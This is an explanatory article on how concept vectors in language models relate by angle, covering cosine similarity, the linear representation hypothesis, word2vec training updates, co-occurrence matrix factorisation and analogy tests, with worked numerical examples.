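# The geometry of concept vectors in language models: alignment, opposition and near-orthogonality

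## Concept vectors, angles and the three-part claim

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The model represents words and concepts as vectors, which are ordered lists of typically several thousand numbers. According to a popular summary of how models organise meaning, vectors for related concepts point in similar directions, vectors for opposite concepts point in opposite directions, and vectors for unrelated concepts are nearly at right angles. How much of this is true depends on which vectors are meant, and researchers use "concept vector" for at least five different things.

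### Vectors and the angle between them

A vector with two coordinates can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet. For example, a = (4, 3) runs four units right and three up, and b = (3, 4) runs three right and four up. Their dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, giving 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, by Pythagoras. The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. This corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction.

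The dot product of a = (4, 3) and (−3, 4) is 12 − 12 = 0, so their cosine is 0 and the vectors are orthogonal, meaning they are at a right angle. The dot product of a and (−4, −3) is −25 and their cosine is −1, so the vectors are antipodal, meaning they point in exactly opposite directions. The vector (8, 6) has the same direction as a but is twice as long. Its dot product with a is 50, twice that of a with itself, but the cosine is still 1 because cosine similarity ignores length.

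The arithmetic is the same with four thousand coordinates, but a small cosine means something different. In two dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees) looks like no relation. In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always very close to a right angle, so 0.1 can be far outside what chance produces. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) puts the typical cosine of two unrelated directions at about ±0.017 for the activations of one model with 7 billion parameters. Judged against this kind of baseline, two vectors are aligned when their cosine is clearly above zero, anti-aligned when it is clearly below, and near-orthogonal when it is about as small as random vectors would give.

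### Where the vectors sit in a model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per token. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, describe the rest of the model as a stack of transformer blocks followed by a second table, the unembedding matrix. The transformer is the network design used in nearly all current language models. The entries of both tables are weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The vectors computed between the two tables are activations, and they depend on the text.

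Those activations are in the residual stream, which holds one running vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer computes an update from the running vectors at this and earlier positions and adds it to the vector. Later layers therefore modify earlier information step by step instead of replacing it, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes. For example, the word "bank" starts with the same embedding in every sentence, but after a few layers its running vector can already differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans.

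At the last layer the model turns the running vector into a prediction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write this step as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final vector for the text x, which they call the embedding of the context, and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of a candidate next token y. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context vector is (1, 2), the unembedding of "king" is (1, 1) and that of "queen" is (0, 2). The dot products are 3 and 4. "Queen" is then e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as "king". If these were the only two tokens in the vocabulary, the model would give them 73% and 27%.

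Training sets all these numbers by gradient descent. The model starts with random values and is given real text. At each position, the training program checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, works out which small change to each number in the model would have raised that probability, and makes those changes. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. No step refers to meaning or angles, so any pattern in the angles is a by-product of getting the probabilities right. Training also does not fully determine the angles. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch the unembedding vectors and shrink the context vectors to match without changing any probability.

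### The claim and where it came from

Put exactly, the three-part claim concerns two vectors that stand for two concepts and that come from the same model by the same recipe:

1. If the concepts are related, the vectors are aligned.
2. If the concepts are opposites, the vectors are anti-aligned; in the strict version, they are antipodal.
3. If the concepts are unrelated, the vectors are near-orthogonal.

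*Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) states the first and third parts in a typical way. It says that a small angle between two vectors means they respond to similar contexts and carry related meanings, and that nearly perpendicular representations are "semantically independent by default". The second part tends to be stated as an expectation. For example, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that sadness and joy are semantic opposites, so their vectors should be anti-correlated, but it reports that the sadness and joy vectors it studied were close to orthogonal.

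The first part of the claim is the oldest. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced two small networks, later known together as word2vec, that learned one vector per word by predicting words from their neighbours. They expected similar words to end up close together, but were surprised that adding and subtracting vectors also captured relationships between words: the vector for "King", minus "Man", plus "Woman", was closest to "Queen". They wrote 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic analogy questions to test this, and counted an answer as correct only if the nearest word, excluding those in the question, was an exact match. With 640-dimensional vectors, their skip-gram network answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones correctly.

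One of their fourteen question types was "opposite", with pairs such as possibly–impossibly and ethical–unethical. The test checks whether the step from "possibly" to "impossibly" matches the step from "ethical" to "unethical". The vectors for both words of a pair could point in nearly the same direction and still pass, so success on these questions is not evidence for the second part of the claim.

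Over the next decade the idea moved from word vectors to whole models. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) traces one intermediate version to 2016 work on the "linear subspace hypothesis", according to which some flat subspace of a model's representations contains all the information about a given concept. The version that caught on came from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that each feature, meaning a property of the input such as "is in French", has its own direction W in the space of activations. When features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The claim that models encode concepts as directions and combine them by adding is called the linear representation hypothesis.

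*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that used the phrase by the end of 2022 (the first, from 1976, was about how people picture numbers along a line), then 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The survey also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions.

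The linear representation hypothesis alone does not restrict the angle between two features' directions, which could be as little as 10 degrees. Writers differ on whether the hypothesis should include the third part of the claim, near-orthogonality. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* gives a formulation in which every activation is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of "nearly orthogonal" unit directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats orthogonality as an additional, stronger property that rarely holds perfectly. Elhage and colleagues expected directions to be almost but not quite orthogonal because of superposition, the storage of more features than the space has dimensions.

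### Five things called a concept vector

The simplest candidate for a concept vector is the embedding or unembedding of a single token. An example is the embedding of "winter" in Gemma 3, a family of open models that Kozlowski and colleagues studied. Such a vector is easy to look up but crude, because many concepts take several tokens to name, and a token like "ring" can mean either a piece of jewellery or an algebraic structure.

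Averaging activations avoids the naming problem. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the residual stream for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text. The result for "desperate" was the "desperate" vector.

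A difference vector is one item's vector minus its counterpart's, such as "queen" minus "king". A single pair is noisy, so Kozlowski and colleagues averaged the differences of ten antonym pairs for each of 28 scales, including kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each average is called a semantic axis. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied the same subtraction to average activations. For each of 1,036 contrasts, they generated 1,000 stories per pole and subtracted one pole's mean activation from the other's.

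A probe vector comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the dot product of an activation with a learned vector to predict a feature's value. The standard example, which Lee and colleagues retell, is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes that tried to tell black discs from white ones were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The activations did encode the positions of the discs, but in terms of "mine" and "yours", which the researchers had not tried first. A probe vector need not be the direction that represents the feature, because training can pick up anything that helps classification. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is disproportionately about men, where a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

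The fifth kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers label a direction by looking at which texts activate it, rather than naming the concept in advance. The best-known example, also in the survey by Lee and colleagues, is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

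### Why the choice matters

The words "hot" and "cold" both appear next to "water", "weather" and "soup", and their token vectors can be quite similar. Suppose they were the two arrows from the beginning, (4, 3) for "hot" and (3, 4) for "cold", which have a cosine of 0.96. Hot minus cold is then (1, −1), cold minus hot is (−1, 1), and the cosine between these differences is exactly −1. The same pair of words can therefore show alignment or opposition, depending on which vectors one compares. But the −1 comes only from reversing the order of subtraction, so any two different vectors would give the same result, including those for "hot" and "Tuesday".

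Difference vectors thus satisfy the strict form of the second part by construction, but raw token vectors are far from satisfying it. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) tabulated cosines between the input embeddings of various models and found them mostly positive, averaging 0.32 in RoBERTa-large and 0.12 in T5-large, two older language models. According to the survey, cosines near −1 seem to be "unheard of".

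Average activations fall in between, and subtracting their mean can change the angles between them. With only two concepts, the subtraction alone makes the vectors antipodal. For example, the mean of (4, 3) and (3, 4) is (3.5, 3.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). With 171 emotions, this effect is tiny. If vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine must be −1/170, or about −0.006. The negative cosines that Sofroniew and colleagues report between emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, are therefore a real finding about where the two lie relative to the average emotion. They do not contradict the LessWrong post, which found joy and sadness nearly orthogonal using vectors built in another way.

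A concept vector also depends on the choice of contrast. Scherbakov and colleagues insist that the pair defines the direction, not a single concept label. Contrasting honesty with deception gives a different vector than contrasting it with tact would. The angle between honesty and some third concept is therefore undefined until we specify what honesty is contrasted with.

Two vectors for the same concept in the same model can even be nearly perpendicular, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be nearly useless for producing it. Gangloff compared average-activation vectors for mathematical concepts with what he calls writing vectors, the directions that most strongly push the model to output the concept's name. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two vectors for each concept ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, and most of these cosines were no larger than those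 between unrelated directions. For emotions the average was 0.06, which is still small but several times the figure for mathematics.

Finally, a measured direction can have large sampling error even when it classifies well. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from eight stories per pole and tested them on pairs of new stories, one from each pole. For the median concept, the vector ranked the pair correctly 81–93% of the time. But two vectors for the same contrast, each built from a separate set of eight stories per pole, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, an angle of more than 60 degrees. With that much sampling error, an angle between the vectors for two different concepts means little. The cosine between repeats rose to 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories per pole, and to above 0.99 with two disjoint halves of the full set.

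### Three questions inside one claim

Measuring the angles between concept vectors requires choosing a model, a layer, a set of texts and a method for extracting the vectors, then computing the cosines and comparing them with a baseline. Lee and colleagues ask for this kind of precision from anyone who asserts the linear representation hypothesis, and claims about angles need it just as much. The baseline is especially important for the third part of the claim, near-orthogonality, because arbitrary vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal even if they represent no concept.

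An explanation of why training produces the angles can be wrong even when the angles are measured correctly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work that attributes the linear encoding of concepts largely to next-word prediction together with the tendencies of gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural format for a network's computation because most of that computation consists of linear functions. Neither argument, as it stands, implies that "hot" and "cold" should point in opposite directions.

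Only an intervention can show whether the model's behaviour depends on the angles. The usual intervention is steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it chose between pairs of activities, and calculated Elo ratings for the activities from its choices. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's tokens raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Kozlowski and colleagues tested the angles directly. They shifted a word's embedding along one semantic axis and measured how the model's answers about the word changed on the other axes. The changes were proportional to the cosine between the axes. For example, shifting "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model describe it as kinder.

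For mathematical concepts, by contrast, Gangloff found that the angles between average-activation vectors do reflect how closely the concepts are related in mathematics. Steering with these vectors had little effect, however. In texts about a specific concept, adding the vector of the more general concept above it raised the frequency of the general concept's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 occurrences per 100 words, and a second model used as a judge did not rate the texts as being more about the general concept.

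## How gradient descent places word vectors

Training improves a model's predictions through many small changes, which also determine the angles between its vectors. These changes are easiest to follow in word2vec, a pair of small networks from 2013, because each update moves only a few vectors and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The final step of a large language model works in much the same way.

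### One update in word2vec

Word2vec's skip-gram network keeps two vectors for every word. It uses the word vector when the word is at the centre of a short window of text, and the context vector when the word appears as a neighbour of another word. A training program moves the window through the text and collects pairs such as "cat" and its neighbour "purrs". Under the usual scheme, negative sampling, the program also draws k random words for each real pair (five is a common choice), and the network has to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, write the network's estimate that a word w and a context c form a real pair as

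σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c)).

The estimate is 0.5 when the dot product is zero. It approaches 1 as the dot product increases and 0 as the dot product decreases.

Gradient descent changes the vectors so that this estimate rises for the real pair and falls for the random ones. Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives the changes. With one real neighbour c, one random word n and a learning rate η, which sets the size of the steps, they are

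w ← w + η (1 − σ(w · c)) c − η σ(w · n) n

c ← c + η (1 − σ(w · c)) w

n ← n − η σ(w · n) w.

The word vector thus moves toward the context vector of the real neighbour, by a step proportional to 1 minus the estimated probability. It moves away from the context vector of the random word, by a step proportional to the estimated probability. If the network already assigns "cat, purrs" a probability of 0.99, the step toward "purrs" is close to zero.

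As an example with invented numbers, let "cat" have the word vector w = (1, 0), "purrs" the context vector c = (0, 1), and the random word "tax" the context vector n = (2, 0), and let η be 0.1. The dot products of w with c and n are 0 and 2, so the network rates the real pair at 0.50 and the random pair at 0.88. The pull on w is 0.1 × 0.50 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.05), and the push is 0.1 × 0.88 × (2, 0) = (0.18, 0). Adding the pull to w and subtracting the push gives the new word vector, (0.82, 0.05). The context vectors also move, to (0.05, 1) for "purrs" and (1.91, 0) for "tax". The network now rates the real pair at 0.52 and the random pair at 0.83.

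The cosine between "cat" and "purrs" has risen from 0 to 0.11. The cosine between "cat" and "tax" has barely changed, from 1 to 0.998, because the push mainly shortened the two vectors. Rong adds in a footnote that "closer" and "farther" in his account refer to the dot product. Training acts on dot products and changes angles only as far as that helps, so the dot product of "cat" and "tax" could fall while the angle between them stayed almost the same.

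None of these updates compares two word vectors, so "cat" and "dog" can become aligned only indirectly, by occurring near "purrs", "fed" or "vet" often enough that the same context vectors pull on both. Rong compares the process to strings between each word and its neighbours, which drag the vectors back and forth until they settle. Levy and Goldberg found it intuitive that words with similar contexts should get similar vectors, but knew of no formal proof that skip-gram produces this result.

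### The same step in next-token prediction

Negative sampling is a shortcut for the original form of the network, which Rong also describes. That form spreads its probability over the entire vocabulary using the softmax, the formula a language model uses to turn the context vector λ and the unembeddings γ into probabilities. With a single word as context, it is a model that predicts one word from another. Word2vec's inventors avoided it because every training example would change the output vector of every word in the vocabulary, as happens when large language models are trained.

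Suppose that the text continues with the token y, and write p(j) for the probability that the model had given to a token j. One step of gradient descent changes the unembeddings as follows:

γ(y) ← γ(y) + η (1 − p(y)) λ for the correct token

γ(j) ← γ(j) − η p(j) λ for every other token.

The correct token's unembedding moves toward the context vector, and every other token's moves away from it in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. In the earlier example of a two-token vocabulary, the context vector was (1, 2), "king" was (1, 1) and "queen" was (0, 2), and the model gave "king" 27% and "queen" 73%. If the actual next token is "king" and η is again 0.1, gradient descent adds 0.073 × (1, 2) ≈ (0.07, 0.15) to "king" and subtracts it from "queen". "King" moves to (1.07, 1.15) and "queen" to (−0.07, 1.85), which raises the probability of "king" from 27% to 43%.

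To reduce the error, the context vector should also move toward the correct token's unembedding and away from the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. In word2vec, the context vector is an entry in a table, so gradient descent can change it directly. A transformer computes the context vector from the whole text, so gradient descent has to change the weights of all the layers, which also shifts the context vectors of other texts.

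A single update pushes "queen" away from a context where it would have made sense, but over many texts the pushes and pulls balance out. If "The soup is too" continues with "hot" 60% of the time and "cold" 40%, the pushes and pulls on both tokens cancel once the model predicts those frequencies. Training pulls tokens that can fill the same gaps toward the same context vectors, which tends to align them, whether they are synonyms, antonyms or days of the week.

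The pushes also have a side effect unrelated to meaning. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates are pushes, and it shares them with every other rare token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the vectors of many tokens drift along shared directions for this reason. This drift gives the vectors of unrelated tokens a positive cosine, which may partly explain why most cosines in embedding tables are above zero.

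### Where the pulls and pushes balance

Levy and Goldberg asked where the word2vec updates come to rest. Take one word w and one context c, and let x be their dot product. The pair occurs #(w, c) times in the corpus, and each time there is a pull of strength 1 − σ(x). The program also draws c as a random word for w about k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| times, where |D| is the number of all pairs, and each time there is a push of strength σ(x). The two balance when

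#(w, c) · (1 − σ(x)) = k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · σ(x).

Since σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, the solution is

x = log( #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a corpus has a million pairs, of which 1,000 involve "cat" and 500 involve "purrs". The two words would occur together 0.5 times by chance. If they occur together 50 times, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is 4.6. With k = 5, the dot product settles at 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0.

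The values of this number form a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Word2vec searches for two sets of low-dimensional vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. This is matrix factorisation, which Levy and Goldberg call implicit because the program never builds the table. With k = 1, the dot product is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance predicts, zero for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative for pairs that occur together less often. A larger k lowers all of these values by the same amount.

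The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires a very large number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained on a version of Wikipedia with 189,533 distinct words, so their table had about 36 billion cells. Word and context vectors of 1,000 dimensions contain only 379 million numbers in total. With k = 5, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. Frequent pairs count for more in that objective, so the network fits them more accurately than rare ones.

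Pairs that never occur together cause a second problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Researchers who built such tables explicitly often replaced all negative entries with zero. Levy and Goldberg defended this practice by pointing out that people easily associate "snow" with "Canada" but would struggle to name words that do not go with "Canada", such as "desert". If the rows of the resulting table are used as word vectors, no cosine between them can be negative, so no two words can be anti-aligned. These vectors nevertheless did very well on tests of word similarity, so those tests are poor evidence about anti-alignment.

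### Which part of the table the vectors keep

When there are too few dimensions to reproduce the table, the vectors have to keep some of it and lose the rest. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which part survives. They simplified word2vec in three ways. They gave each word one vector instead of two, they reweighted the pairs so that every cell of the table counts equally, and they replaced the loss, the quantity that training reduces, with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the loss for the pair becomes, up to the weighting,

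P_ij (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j (x²/4 + x).

The lowest point of this curve is at x = M*_ij, where

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)).

M* is a normalised co-occurrence matrix. It measures how far a pair departs from chance, relative to the average of its actual and its chance probability. Close to chance it almost equals the PMI, but it never leaves the range from −2 to 2:

| How often the pair occurs, relative to chance | PMI | M* |
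|---|---|---|
| never | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.43 times | −0.85 | −0.8 |
| exactly as often | 0 | 0 |
| 2.33 times | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 1 |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 1.96 |

The limits at both ends make a large practical difference. Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion words of Wikipedia and tested them on Mikolov and colleagues' analogy questions. Word2vec got 68.0% right. Vectors computed from M* without word2vec training got 66.3%. Vectors computed the same way from the PMI table got only 8.4%, because rare pairs with hugely negative entries dominated the fit. Setting the negative entries to zero raised this only to 50.6%.

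To say what the vectors keep, one needs the eigenmodes of M*. An eigenmode is a pattern of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, that comes back multiplied by a constant when one multiplies M* by it. The constant is the eigenvalue, and its size shows how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Karkada and colleagues proved that the best d-dimensional vectors are built from the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, provided that these eigenvalues are not negative. The coordinate number μ of word i is

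W_iμ = Φ_iμ √λ_μ,

where Φ_iμ is the number that word i has in pattern μ, and λ_μ is the eigenvalue of that pattern. One may rotate all the vectors together without changing the loss. The theory therefore fixes the dot products and the angles, but not the individual coordinates.

The strongest patterns in Wikipedia are topics. For word2vec, the words closest to the first direction were names such as "Jones", "Scott" and "Gary". Those closest to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "adjacent" and "located". Karkada and colleagues read these directions as biography, government and geography. The eleventh was about war, and the hundredth had no evident theme, with "il", "northern" and "worker" among its nearest words. A word on the negative side of the government direction tends to be absent from texts about government, but that does not make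 it the opposite of anything. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of table to explain why "king" minus "queen" runs parallel to "man" minus "woman".

The vectors also pick up the patterns in order of eigenvalue, largest first. If training starts from very small random vectors, the strength of each pattern stays near its starting value s² for a while, then rises steeply to its eigenvalue λ at a time of about (1/λ) · ln(λ/s²). Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

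### An example with four words

Suppose that a corpus contains English and French texts, and consider only "cat", "dog", English "and" and French "et". "Cat" and "dog" often turn up together. "And" and "et" mean the same but avoid each other, because most texts keep to one language. With invented values, M* could be:

| | cat | dog | and | et |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
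| and | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| et | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

According to the earlier table, a value of 0.8 means the pair occurs 2.33 times as often as chance predicts, and −0.8 means 0.43 times as often. Each word occurs near another copy of itself three times as often as chance predicts.

This matrix has four eigenmodes. Two have the eigenvalue 1.8. The first gives "cat" and "dog" 0.71 each and the other words zero, and the second gives "and" 0.71 and "et" −0.71. The remaining two have the eigenvalue 0.2. One gives "cat" and "dog" opposite values, and the other gives "and" and "et" the same value.

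With two dimensions, only the first two patterns fit. Each coordinate is 0.71 × √1.8 = 0.95, so "cat" and "dog" both get the vector (0.95, 0), "and" gets (0, 0.95) and "et" gets (0, −0.95). The cosine is 1 for "cat" and "dog", −1 for "and" and "et", and 0 for "cat" and "and". With four dimensions, the weaker patterns add two coordinates of size 0.71 × √0.2 = 0.32:

- cat = (0.95, 0, 0.32, 0)
- dog = (0.95, 0, −0.32, 0)
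- and = (0, 0.95, 0, 0.32)
- et = (0, −0.95, 0, 0.32)

All four vectors now have length 1, and their cosines, 0.8, −0.8 and 0, equal the entries of M*. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives the general rule that each additional dimension adds a finer pattern, and that the dot products between the vectors equal M* once there are enough dimensions, provided no eigenvalue is negative.

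All three relations from the popular summary appear in this example, and with two dimensions they appear in their strict form. But the two words whose vectors point in opposite directions have the same meaning. The sign of the cosine depends on whether words tend to appear together in text, and they may not for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as the language of the document. A pair of true opposites that often share a sentence would get a positive entry.

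The cosines of exactly 1 and −1 are also artefacts of having too few dimensions. The pairs have values of only 0.8 and −0.8 in the table, but the two-dimensional vectors drop the patterns that contain the remaining differences. Stopping training early has the same effect, even with four dimensions. If each pattern starts at a strength of 0.0001, the two strong patterns emerge after about 5 units of time and the two weak ones after about 38, so at time 15 the four-dimensional vectors still have cosines of almost exactly 1 and −1.

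Real word2vec is more complicated because it keeps separate word and context vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, analysed this case for a particular random starting point. With enough dimensions, the dot products between word vectors then equal |M*|, which is M* with the sign of every negative eigenvalue reversed. This changes nothing in the four-word example, where all the eigenvalues are positive. Now suppose "cat" and "dog" rarely repeat within a window, so each word's entry with itself is 0.2 instead of 1, while the entry for the pair stays at 0.8. The eigenvalues are then 1 and −0.6. A network with one vector per word cannot represent the negative eigenvalue, so it keeps only the first pattern and gives the pair a cosine of 1. With separate vectors, |M*| has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2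 for the pair, so the cosine is 0.25.

This complication is common in real text. In the 10,000-word table from Wikipedia, only 4,795 eigenvalues were zero or positive, so one cannot generally read the cosine of two words from their entry in M* alone. The rest of the table also matters, because multiplying |M*| by itself gives the dot products between entire rows of M*. Two words that have similar associations with the rest of the vocabulary therefore tend to align even if they seldom occur together. In the 2026 paper, for example, the months kept their circular arrangement after the researchers removed all information about how often months occur with each other.

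### From word2vec to transformers

The theory of M* concerns networks that learn only from pairs of words, whereas a transformer learns from long contexts in which order matters. The main reason to expect a connection is that language models also learn simple statistics first. In work cited by He and colleagues, models began by predicting from the frequencies of single words, then approximately from pairs of adjacent words, and only later from richer contexts. Karkada and colleagues (2026) cite three more studies with the same finding, and suggest that models build their contextual representations on top of these simpler statistics.

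He and colleagues measured how early the unembeddings take shape in Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from throughout training. In the 160-million-parameter version, they trained probes to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the unembedding vectors alone. The median accuracy rose from 0.50, equivalent to guessing, at the start of training to 0.87 at the end. All 35 categories had become recognisable by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. This fits the idea that simple statistics organise the vectors, although the timing alone does not show that co-occurrence is the cause.

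In 2026, Karkada and colleagues tested directly whether counts of word pairs can predict the geometry of Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters. They used co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia to predict how the vectors for months and for years would be arranged, and the predictions agreed well with the model's activations. For US states, they used no counts but assumed that states closer together on the map co-occur more often, and chose the parameters by eye. The predicted patterns again resembled those in the model. These results are the strongest evidence that the findings about word2vec carry over to transformers, but they cover only a few sets of words with an unusually regular structure, none of which contains pairs of opposites. A study of two other models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, adds some indirect support. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, it found linear representations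 for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

The order of learning is less certain to carry over to language models. In the 2025 theory, longer training adds weaker patterns. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that longer training filtered the weaker patterns out in networks that memorise the connections in a graph. If language models behaved like these networks, more training would drive the cosines in the four-word example toward 1 and −1 instead of away from them. Whether patterns are learned one at a time also depends on the loss. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that all the patterns emerge together in a simplified model of next-token prediction with a suitably weighted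 squared error.

The theory's most obvious omission is context. Word2vec gives "May" a single vector that mixes the month with the verb, which shifts it out of the pattern formed by the other months. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the word alone, the same distortion appeared and persisted through all the layers. When they used "The month of the year is May" instead, it faded over successive layers. M* also ignores word order, since it counts "New York" and "York New" as the same pair. And it doesn't account for how a model splits text into tokens, which can shape the geometry by itself. In Gemma's vectors for US states, the strongest pattern separated states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

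This account also has a gap for the middle layers. The softmax update acts directly only on the unembeddings and the final context vector, while vectors in the middle of the model change in whatever way helps the layers after them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent favours parallel difference vectors in a simplified softmax model, but Lee and colleagues point out that results of this type hold only for the last layer.

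Even at the last layer, the unembeddings and the context vectors can develop at different times. At step 512, less than 1% of the way through training, a probe on the final activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia could identify almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" at random. The context vectors for singular and plural subjects already differed along some direction, but the difference between the unembeddings of the two verb forms did not yet point that way. He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembeddings. A higher rate made the unembeddings develop earlier but left the final loss nearly unchanged. Angles measured early in training can therefore reflect a training setting as much as the training text.

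Finally, M* describes pretraining text, but most people use models that developers have trained further on example conversations and ratings of the models' answers. The 2026 test used the base version of the Gemma model, which had not gone through this post-training. A reward for helpful or harmless answers is not a statistic of word pairs, so the theory does not predict how post-training moves the vectors for concepts such as honesty or refusal.

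## Why differences between word pairs run parallel

The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" points in roughly the same direction as "man" minus "woman". This claim compares two difference vectors and leaves open how "king" and "queen" themselves lie relative to each other. Suppose the four words have these vectors:

- man = (2, −1, −1)
- woman = (2, −1, 1)
- king = (2, 1, −1)
- queen = (2, 1, 1)

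The second coordinate stands for royalty and the third for gender. "King" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" are both (0, 0, −2), so the cosine between these differences is 1, while the cosine between "king" and "queen" is 4/6, or 0.67. Doubling the second and third coordinates of every word keeps the differences parallel, but it lowers the cosine between "king" and "queen" to 0.33 and makes "king" and "woman" anti-aligned, with a cosine of −0.33.

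The linear representation hypothesis requires the differences between word pairs to be parallel when the pairs vary in the same concept. Otherwise, gender would have one direction for words about royalty and another for words about other people, and a probe trained on one group would fail on the other.

### What the analogy test measures

Mikolov and colleagues used analogy questions such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" to look for parallel differences, but excluded each question's three words from the possible answers. According to *Sentence Analogies* (2020), this exclusion drastically raises scores. Without it, the word nearest the result is usually one of the three, most often the starting word ("king" in this example). *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) credits this observation to Linzen and traces the problem to the differences themselves.

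Adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" gives a point one step away from "king". If the step from "king" to "queen" is equally long, that point is closer to "queen" than to "king" only when the angle between the two steps is below 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). *Analogies minus analogy test* concludes that the differences in the usual questions are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work. They can still be much more similar than chance would produce. A cosine of 0.3 would fail the test without exclusions, but it is about five times the typical value for random vectors with 300 dimensions.

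Linzen (2016) pointed out in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that a correct answer to an analogy question may not depend on parallel differences. "Debug" and "debugging" have similar vectors, so adding their difference to "scream" barely moves it. Once the words in the question are excluded, the nearest word may be "screaming" only because it is the closest neighbour of "scream". Linzen proposed comparing the method with baselines that ignore the difference. He also proposed reversing the questions, since consistent differences should lead from "screaming" to "scream" as reliably as from "scream" to "screaming".

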